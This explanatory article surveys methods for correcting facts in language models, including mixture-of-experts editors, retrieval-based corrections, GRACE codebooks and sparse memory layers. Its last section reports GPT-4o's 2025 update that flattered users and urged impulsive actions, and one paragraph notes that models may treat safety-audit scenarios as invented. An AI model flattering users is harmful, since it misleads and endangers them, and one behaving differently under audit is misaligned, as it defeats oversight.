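Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B model has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token. About 3.3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active at a time. At the same ratio, a 200-billion-parameter model would use 22 billion per token. This reduces the computation needed for each answer, but all 400 gigabytes of parameters have to stay available because the next token may use different experts.

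Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore contains 128 memories of the kind ROME edits, and its output blends eight of them. To see why this makes editing difficult, suppose a layer has four experts and its router picks two. For the last token of "Bell Labs", the experts get scores of 2, 1, 0.9 and −1, so the router picks experts 1 and 2, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. An editor wants to move the layer's output by one point towards Nokia.

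Because the layer uses only 27% of expert 2's output, an editor who changes only that expert has to move its output by 3.7 points to move the layer's output by one point. On another prompt with a similar key that gives expert 2 a weight of 0.9, the layer's output would then move by 3.3 points. If a different opening raises expert 3's score to 1 and lowers expert 2's to 0.9, the router picks experts 1 and 3, and the edit has no effect. Moving the outputs of both experts 1 and 2 by one point is safer, because the layer's output still moves by one point on the original prompt and by 0.73 points on the reworded one.

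Attention at each token covers only that token and earlier ones, so rewording a prompt can affect the routing at the subject's last token only if it changes the subject's name or the words before it. But the routers also choose experts for every later token, and the whole sentence can affect those choices. Neither of the two studies of editing methods built for mixture-of-experts models measured how often rewording a prompt changes which experts are chosen.

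An edit can also change the routing in later layers, because it alters the vectors that their routers receive. A small shift is enough to reverse a close decision, such as one between experts with scores of 1 and 0.9, and the model then uses a different expert in an unedited layer.

Some wrong answers may come from the router. Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) note in *Routing by Analogy* that developers usually train the router once and then freeze it, which makes its choices unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of text. They improved a model's results without retraining the experts, by looking up which ones had worked best for similar tokens. When a poor choice of experts causes a wrong answer, rewriting a fact inside an expert is a questionable fix.

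### MoEEdit: one expert at a time

Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, extended AlphaEdit's approach to experts. Their method leaves the routers alone and edits the experts' second matrices:

1. Run the model on 100,000 samples of text and collect the keys that each expert produces. For each expert, build a projection Pₙ that keeps only the directions these keys hardly use.
2. For each fact i, search for the layer output vᵢ that makes the model give the new answer, much as ROME does.
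3. Find the updates Δₙ that bring the blended output close to vᵢ while staying small, by minimising Σᵢ |Σₙ gᵢₙ(Wₙ + ΔₙPₙ)kᵢₙ − vᵢ|² + λ Σₙ |Δₙ|².
4. Solve this for one expert at a time while holding the others fixed, and go through the experts several times in random order.

For a single fact, the solution for one expert is

Δₙ = gₙ r k̃ᵀ / (gₙ²|k̃|² + λ)

Here k̃ is the projected key and r is the part of the required change that the other experts haven't yet supplied. Each expert's update corrects what is left, so the fact is spread over all the experts the router chose for it.

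Solving for all experts together would be exact but impractical. With 128 experts and keys of 1,000 numbers, it would need a matrix with 128,000 rows and columns, which would take up 66 gigabytes, compared with four megabytes for one expert's matrix.

The projection also protects the routing. On text whose keys lie in the protected directions, every expert gives the same output as before, so the next router receives the same vector and selects the same experts. As with AlphaEdit, this protection covers only the sampled keys and combinations of them. Each expert processes only the tokens its router sends it. If the router spread 100,000 tokens evenly, each of the 128 experts would receive 6,250. A rarely used expert could receive far fewer and so have less protection.

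To measure routing changes, the researchers compared the experts chosen for each token before and after editing. They divided the number of experts in both sets by the number in at least one. If one expert out of eight changes, the similarity is 7/9, or 78%. After 1,000 edits, MoEEdit's average similarity in later layers was 87–90%, or about one changed expert for every two tokens. Similarity rose slightly from layer 11 to layer 40, so the changes did not build up from layer to layer. Without the projection, MoEEdit's similarity was 73–74%, compared with 24–31% for plain fine-tuning, so the projection explains only part of MoEEdit's advantage over fine-tuning.

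### The tensor-structured method

MoEEdit is slow because it goes through the experts one by one in every edited layer. In May 2026 Maksimov and colleagues proposed a faster method, MoTE. They reasoned that experts trained together share much of their structure, and stacked the matrices of all the experts in a layer into one three-dimensional block of numbers, a tensor. A standard technique called Tucker decomposition then finds the main patterns in the block. MoTE restricts the update of expert j to the form

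Δⱼ = U_out (Σₐ cⱼₐGₐ) U_inᵀ Pⱼ

U_in and U_out contain the main input and output directions of the existing weights, and cⱼₐ is how strongly expert j uses shared pattern a. The method computes all of these once, before any editing. Pⱼ is the same kind of projection as in MoEEdit. The method then only has to find the small matrices Gₐ, which all the experts share.

An algebraic identity makes the remaining calculation cheap. If the columns of Ψ describe the edits, then

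Ψᵀ(ΨΨᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹Ψᵀ

The matrix to invert on the left has a row for every number in the description of an edit. The one on the right has a row for every edit, so it is 50 by 50 for a batch of 50 edits. MoTE also solves the problem only at the last edited layer and applies a half, a third and so on of that solution to the layers before it, whereas MEMIT runs the model again after each layer.

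For 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoTE took 77 seconds and MoEEdit took 477. These times exclude the search for the target outputs, which both methods need, so the overall percentage saving is smaller.

### Results on models of 20 to 35 billion parameters

Both studies made 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 50. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, in percent. The last column gives the range across groups of later layers.

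| Method | Edit prompt | Rewordings | Neighbours unchanged | Routing similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 13.3 | 15.1 | 84.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 80.7 | 64.0 | 41.4 | 24–31 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 82.4 | 22.8 | 71.5 | 47–54 |
| AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA | 51.9 | 49.8 | 48.1 | 16–27 |
| UnKE, designed for editing longer texts | 89.3 | 82.9 | 48.2 | 42–52 |
| MoEEdit | 99.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 | 87–90 |
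| MoTE | 97.0 | 82.6 | 79.6 | 60–74 |

The two methods designed for experts, MoEEdit and MoTE, clearly did best on this model. On GPT-OSS-20B, which uses four of 32 experts per token, both installed at least 94% of the edits, but only 44% (MoEEdit) and 38% (MoTE) carried over to rewordings. Plain fine-tuning reached 58% on rewordings but changed many more neighbouring facts. Maksimov and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer. MoEEdit scored 79% on rewordings and MoTE 68%, even though the researchers had halved MoEEdit's number of passes to save time.

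The comparison with methods made for ordinary models is weaker than it looks in the table. It doesn't include ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. The closest substitute is a version of MoTE without the shared patterns, which scored 94.8% on edit prompts and 69.7% on rewordings. The fine-tuning runs may also have been poorly tuned. On zsRE, plain fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the edited questions from 41% to 6%, which looks more like a broken model than a fair test of the method. The later paper evidently took its figures for the four older methods from the earlier one, since they match to the last decimal, so the two studies don't confirm each other on this point. The later paper did rerun MoEEdit, which scored 86.5% on rewordings instead of the earlier 94.1%.

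It is also unclear how much stable routing matters. MoTE changed one or two of the eight experts for a typical token and still came within two points of MoEEdit's original score on neighbours. But both studies used the lenient CounterFact scoring, which compares the probabilities of two answers, and neither tested whether the edited models could still reason, translate or do arithmetic.

Some models have a shared expert that processes every token, and an editor can avoid part of the problem by changing only that expert. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 corrections to a small Qwen model this way. When the model wrote its own answers, it got 96% of the edited questions right but only 41% of the rewordings. Its average on general tests fell from 47.1 to 45.6.

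### Whether size helps

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) concluded that editing has fewer side effects in larger models. It tested the general abilities of edited Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. With ROME, the larger models' abilities declined more slowly as edits accumulated. With MEMIT, size seemed to make no difference, so the conclusion depends on the editing method.

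*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a formula in which the number of edits a model tolerates grows with the square root of the length of its vectors. With ROME, the limit was about five edits for GPT-2 Small and 13 for Llama-2-7B, close to the predictions. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, has vectors three times as long as Llama-2-7B's. If everything else in the formula stayed the same, GPT-3's limit would be about 22 edits, only nine more than Llama-2-7B's for 25 times as many parameters. The formula was less accurate for MEMIT, predicting 38 edits when the measured limit was about 25. The tests included no model larger than seven billion parameters.

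The largest systematic test is by Yang and colleagues, who edited Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their method, LocFT-BF, fine-tunes one matrix in one layer. It trains on the whole set of edits several times in mixed batches, whereas earlier work trained on each edit until the model learned it and then moved on. That change alone raised the success rate of an existing fine-tuning method on Llama-3-8B from 75% to 99.7%, because later edits no longer overwrote earlier ones.

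At every model size tested, LocFT-BF made at least 99% of 1,000 zsRE edits successfully, with little loss of general ability. Its success rate on reworded prompts fell from 83% at 7 billion parameters to 78% at 14 billion and 68% at both 32 and 72 billion. Two competing methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit, made fewer successful edits at 14 billion than at 7 billion, also with little change in general ability.

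Size may not be the cause. The researchers searched for the best layer only in the smallest model and used the same relative depth in the others, because a full search at 72 billion parameters would have taken too much compute. A single matrix is also a smaller share of a larger model.

They then put 100,000 edits into the 72-billion-parameter model. It answered 99.8% of the edited questions correctly and 57.6% of the rewordings, and its average score on general tests fell from 64.8 to 62.5. Other methods caused models to collapse after far fewer edits. But this method trains on all the edits together, so adding a correction requires training on the old ones again.

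### Above 100 billion parameters

The largest models edited with MoEEdit and MoTE had 30 and 35 billion parameters, respectively. Very few experiments have used larger models. Luo and colleagues included a 123-billion-parameter model in their tests of AlphaEdit. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues changed weights in the 176-billion-parameter Bloom, but to remove knowledge of a topic rather than correct a fact. Højmark and Scheurer trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, on synthetic documents. No published experiment seems to have corrected individual wrong answers in the weights of a model of about 200 billion parameters and then tested reworded questions, the consequences of the corrected facts, and damage to the model.

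Some conclusions from small models hold at any size. Prompts that share weights can interfere with each other, and fitting one sentence never determines the answers to all related questions. But nobody can predict from measurements on an eight-billion-parameter model how many edits a 200-billion-parameter model can take and still work, which layer to change, or how often a reworded question will bring back the old answer. It isn't even clear whether larger models are easier or harder to edit, since ROME worked better in larger Pythia models, while larger Qwen2.5 models did worse on reworded questions.

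Sutradhar and Roger ran into this problem in November 2026. They had hoped their method for making models believe facts in the prompt would help in safety audits, which place a model in invented situations designed to elicit misbehavior. Early tests on a small model showed no benefit, because small models often already acted as if they believed the invented situation. A larger model might be more likely to treat the situation as invented, which would leave more room for the method to help, but the method might also work less well on it.

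## Correcting the answer without changing the weights

A developer who can't predict what a change to the weights will do can leave them alone and supply the corrected fact whenever a question needs it. Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), the lookup method that beat every weight editor in the tests by Ren and colleagues, works this way. *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) introduced the method.

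### From a stored sentence to an answer

SCR keeps corrections as ordinary sentences in a separate store, for example "Bell Labs is owned by Nokia". It handles each question in three steps:

1. A small separate model, the retriever, turns the question and the stored sentences into vectors and picks the few sentences most similar to the question.
2. The language model reads these sentences and the question. It has to return the sentence that best matches what the question asks, or reply that none is relevant.
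3. If the model chose a sentence, SCR puts it in the prompt with an instruction to answer from it. If not, the model gets the question alone.

The second step is needed because similarity is a poor guide to relevance. "Who founded Bell Labs?" shares most of its words with a question about the owner, but the stored sentence answers only the question about the owner. He and colleagues found that questions about a different property of a corrected subject were often very similar to the stored sentence.

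### 60 points against 24

Ren and colleagues gave SCR and the weight editors the same 100 zsRE facts, one after another, on DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama-8B. These are the percentages of correct answers afterwards:

| Method | Edited questions | Rewordings | Unrelated questions | Consequences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 6.47 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.25 |
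| GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 | 15.13 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 24.16 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 | 60.19 |

The unedited model got only 15.5% of the unrelated questions right, so a method that answered everything else perfectly and left those answers unchanged would average about 79%. SCR did as well on rewordings as on the original questions, which no weight editor managed. It also got about six times as many consequences right as AlphaEdit, but still missed more than half.

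SCR was also better with news-like events. After a single event, Llama-3.1-8B with SCR correctly answered 44% of the questions about what had changed, compared with 15% with AlphaEdit.

Combining the two approaches didn't help. With 1,000 facts, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 56.3 using SCR alone and 51.2 using SCR on top of AlphaEdit's changes to the weights. With SCR on top of 500 MEMIT edits, it scored zero, because the edits had damaged the model so badly that it couldn't use a correct sentence in its prompt.

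SCR's lead may be overstated for several reasons. Song, He and Sun worked on both studies. The edited facts were false, the store contained the right sentence for every edited question, and no other document in the prompt contradicted it. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. AlphaEdit is also sensitive to its settings. On Llama-3.1-8B, changing one of them raised its success on edited questions from 37% to 67%. The comparison omits training on synthetic documents, which produces beliefs that withstand argument better than prompted facts do. Ren and colleagues treat SCR more as a reference point than as a competitor.

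### Fourteen seconds once, or 0.84 seconds every time

Adding a sentence to SCR's store takes almost no time, while AlphaEdit needed about 14 seconds per fact on Llama-3.1-8B. But SCR took 1.67 seconds to answer a question, compared with 0.83 for the model edited with AlphaEdit. With 100 corrections, SCR's slower answers use up the time it saved on editing after about 1,700 questions. Over 100 million questions, the extra 0.84 seconds per question adds up to about 2.7 years of computing time.

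This delay affects every question, including those unrelated to a correction, because SCR has to search the store and query the model to determine whether a correction applies. The size of the store matters much less. Going from 100 to 1,000 facts added less than a tenth of a second.

### Recognising the question

Accuracy fell more than speed as the store grew. SCR answered 97% of the edited questions correctly with 10 facts in the store, 95% with 100, 85% with 1,000 and 84% with the full set of about 1,300. Even the full set is small, so these figures don't show how SCR would do with the hundreds of thousands of corrections that a widely used model might need.

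The confirmation step seems to be a weak point. On Qwen3-14B, SCR answered 85% of the edited questions correctly with the full set of facts in the store, but only 49% with a single fact. The retriever can't pick the wrong sentence from a store of one, so the model must often have rejected or ignored the right one. Llama-3.1-8B also did better with more than one sentence to choose from. With 100 facts in the store, it answered 80% correctly when the retriever supplied one sentence and 95% when it supplied three.

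The model also accepts sentences it should reject. Ren and colleagues checked how many answers to unrelated questions stayed identical, token for token. With SCR, 65% did when the store held one fact and 46% after the full sequence. SCR leaves the prompt unchanged when the model finds nothing relevant, so the changed answers suggest that the model often accepted irrelevant sentences. Some of the changes may be harmless differences in wording, since accuracy on these questions hardly moved. With AlphaEdit, only 1% of the answers stayed identical.

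Questions that don't name the subject are harder still. Someone might ask, "In which country is the company that owns the birthplace of the transistor headquartered?" The stored sentence about Bell Labs and Nokia shares almost no words with that question, so the retriever could easily miss it. The model would then answer from its weights, which still encode Google as the owner.

### When the prompt and the training disagree

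Even when the prompt contains the right sentence, the model may still give the answer it learned in training. How often this happens depends heavily on the test. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several earlier results. In a 2021 study, researchers swapped a name in a passage, and models kept their trained answer 47% of the time. In a 2024 study that used fluently written passages supporting the new answer, models followed the passage 96% of the time. With 50 to 100 passages in the prompt, models gave the memorised answer in less than 3.6% of cases.

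*Three Regimes* attributes the gap between 47% and 96% to the quality of the evidence. If that is right, a short article about Nokia's purchase would work better than the single sentence SCR supplies. According to *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), earlier work found that the model's choice also depends partly on how prominent the subject was in the training data and partly on how the claim in the prompt is worded.

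A model that readily relies on text in its prompt has the opposite weakness. In another result that *Three Regimes* cites, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 89.2% of answers right on tasks that required its trained knowledge. When the prompt included plausible text that contradicted this knowledge, accuracy fell to 33.7%. A developer who puts a correction in the prompt wants the model to rely on the prompt over its training only when the prompt is right.

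Some researchers have looked for the part of the model that determines whether it gives its trained answer or the one in the prompt. Earlier work identified attention heads that push the model towards the prompt and others that push it towards memory. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports later findings that these heads can swap roles when the strength of the conflict changes slightly, so adjusting one head is unreliable. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, had more success with a direction in the running vector. Moving the vector along it shifts the model towards the prompt's answer, or back towards the trained one. A direction learned from simple factual conflicts also worked when the model had to use retrieved documents, stored memories or rules.

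Strengthening this direction could make a model more likely to follow SCR's corrections without changing its weights. But Lou and colleagues interpret the direction as a general preference for outside information, so strengthening it would presumably also make the model more likely to accept a false document. A system could strengthen it only when the prompt contains a checked correction, but the system would again have to recognise which questions the correction applies to.

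Leaving the weights alone doesn't guarantee that other answers stay the same. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) updated Qwen3-8B using the changes between four monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. One method repeatedly rewrote the model's prompt and kept the versions that scored best on facts that had changed. The model learned those facts but did worse on facts that had stayed the same, which the scoring didn't cover. A fine-tuning method in the same test also did worse on unchanged facts, with its score falling from about 0.30 to 0.15.

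### GRACE's stored corrections

Another option is to store corrections inside the model but apart from its weights. *Aging with GRACE* (2022) introduced a method, GRACE, that keeps them in a list called a codebook. Each entry consists of two vectors, a key and a value. The key is the internal vector that a corrected question produced at one layer. When a new question's vector at that layer falls within a set radius of the key, the value replaces the layer's output.

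A developer can inspect the codebook's entries or remove it to restore the original model. In the token-for-token check by Ren and colleagues, GRACE left 100% of unrelated answers identical. But it rarely applies a correction to anything except the stored question. In tests by He and colleagues, three models edited with GRACE answered 92–97% of the edited questions correctly. They answered fewer than 4% of the reworded questions correctly, about the same as without the edit.

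A larger radius seems the obvious remedy. An example with two-number vectors shows why it may not work:

| Question | Vector | Distance from the key |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns Bell Labs? (the stored key) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Which company does Bell Labs belong to? | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.67 |
| Who founded Bell Labs? | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.32 |

Any radius large enough to include the rewording also includes the question about the founder, which would then get the answer "Nokia". He and colleagues increased GRACE's radius from 1 to 15 and saw only a marginal improvement on rewordings. They conclude that the vector at a single token doesn't contain enough information to group questions by meaning. With a small radius, the codebook needs many more entries. In one of the original experiments with a radius of 0.1, it grew to 547 entries and still covered only 60% of new questions.

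*EngramEdit* uses words as the trigger instead of distance. It works on models that have a built-in table of vectors for short sequences of words. After 2,000 consecutive edits, it had changed 9,253 of these vectors, an average of between four and five per edit. When the researchers switched off the changes for particular facts, the model no longer produced the new versions, so the corrections were stored in those vectors and a developer could withdraw them. Because each correction is tied to particular words, one stored under "Bell Labs" might not apply to a question about "Bell Telephone Laboratories".

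### A million memory slots

Both GRACE and SCR need a rule for when to apply a correction. A memory layer learns that rule during the model's training. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such a layer lets a model learn new facts without losing old ones.

They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a pool of one million memory slots replaced the MLP block in the middle layer. Each slot has a key and a value, both learned. For each token, the layer does the following:

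1. It turns the token's vector into four queries.
2. For each query, it finds the 32 slots whose keys match best.
3. It averages the values of those slots, giving more weight to better matches, and passes the result on.

An ordinary MLP matrix uses every weight to process every token. Here a token reads at most 128 of a million slots, so changing one slot affects only text whose tokens read it. To search a million keys quickly, the layer builds each key from two halves. Two lists of about a thousand half-keys give a million combinations, and the layer compares a query with only those two lists.

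Reading few slots isn't enough to prevent damage, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and almost all text reads them. Lin and colleagues therefore train only the slots that are specific to the new fact. They choose them with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score of a slot = (its share of all reads in this batch) × ln((B + 1) / (b + 1))

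B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and b is how many of those batches read the slot. Suppose a batch about Bell Labs makes 10,000 reads. One slot gets 50 of them, but all 1,000 ordinary batches also read it, so its score is 0.005 × ln(1001/1001) = 0. A second slot gets only 20 reads, but just nine ordinary batches read it, so its score is 0.002 × ln(1001/10) = 0.009. Training therefore changes the second slot and not the first. In the main test with single facts, training could change the 500 highest-scoring slots in each batch, and every other parameter in the model stayed fixed.

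The model learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, each from a batch of paraphrases. The researchers then measured how much its score had fallen on Natural Questions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions:

| Method | Drop on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

Full fine-tuning, LoRA and the sparse method had learned the new facts about equally well. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the sparse method used plain gradient steps and the other two used Adam. When all three used Adam, the sparse method still forgot less, but by a smaller margin. With plain gradient steps, full fine-tuning and LoRA forgot less than they had with Adam, but also learned less.

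Counting the slots also gives a rough idea of how much of the model one fact needs. For each fact, the researchers counted the slots shared by the question and all the training paraphrases, and typically found 100 to 500. Training fewer was often enough. To teach the model that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* is called Vienna, they had to train only 25 slots, although the texts shared 169.

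So a developer can choose where a new fact goes and know which slots changed, which is more than fine-tuning an ordinary model allows. But this doesn't locate an old mistake, because the other 21 layers have ordinary MLP blocks, and a link between Bell Labs and Google could be stored in any of them. The researchers measured forgetting on general tests, not on other facts about the same subjects, where ROME and MEMIT do most of their damage. They also note that retrieval is the natural solution for facts today. Their longer-term aim is for models to use experience to learn skills, such as coding, that a developer can't easily look up and put in a prompt.

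### Smaller models in the follow-up tests

Two follow-up studies in 2026 used a smaller model. A group at the University of Michigan tried to add memory layers to Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion parameters. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three of its MLP blocks. This damaged the model immediately, so they had to train the new layers on general conversations before they could teach it anything.

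In the second study, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the MLP blocks and added memory beside them. They trained the model on medical entrance exam questions and checked whether it got worse at other tasks.

| Method | Medical questions | General trivia | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
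| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The sparse method forgot almost nothing, but it learned only about half as much as the others. This is weaker evidence than Meta's experiment, where the methods learned equally well, because a LoRA run that stopped earlier might also have forgotten less. The result also depends on how the researchers chose the slots. The table shows results from a new selection rule. With the formula from the Meta paper, the same design gained only 0.2 points on the medical questions. Gupta and colleagues call the study a work in progress.

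*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) reports larger experiments comparing mixture-of-experts models with other designs after further training on books, mathematics, code or German. An ordinary model with one billion parameters forgot 21% more of its original training text than a mixture of experts with 500 million active parameters. A new design that also routes tokens to separate attention blocks forgot 3% less than the mixture of experts. Mixing in 25% of the old training text helped much more, reducing forgetting by about 70% in all three. These experiments concern whole subjects, so they don't show that one fact can be corrected in a mixture of experts.

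### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI had to correct a model already in use after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

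OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. A system prompt applies to every question, so unlike SCR, it doesn't require identifying which ones need the correction. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

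OpenAI traced the fault to the training process, not to particular weights. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. That was an early assessment, and the company didn't report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

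The tests required for release did not measure flattery, so they missed the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It then added flattery to its release tests and said it would hold back future models over behaviour problems, even when other measurements looked good.

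Neither statement mentions an attempt to find and change the weights responsible. Restoring the old version was more certain to work, because its weights were known and had already been in use for some time. But it also removed the update's intended improvements and brought back any errors the update had fixed. It was possible only because the fault was new. GPT-J's mistake about Bell Labs dates from its original training, so no earlier version has the right answer.
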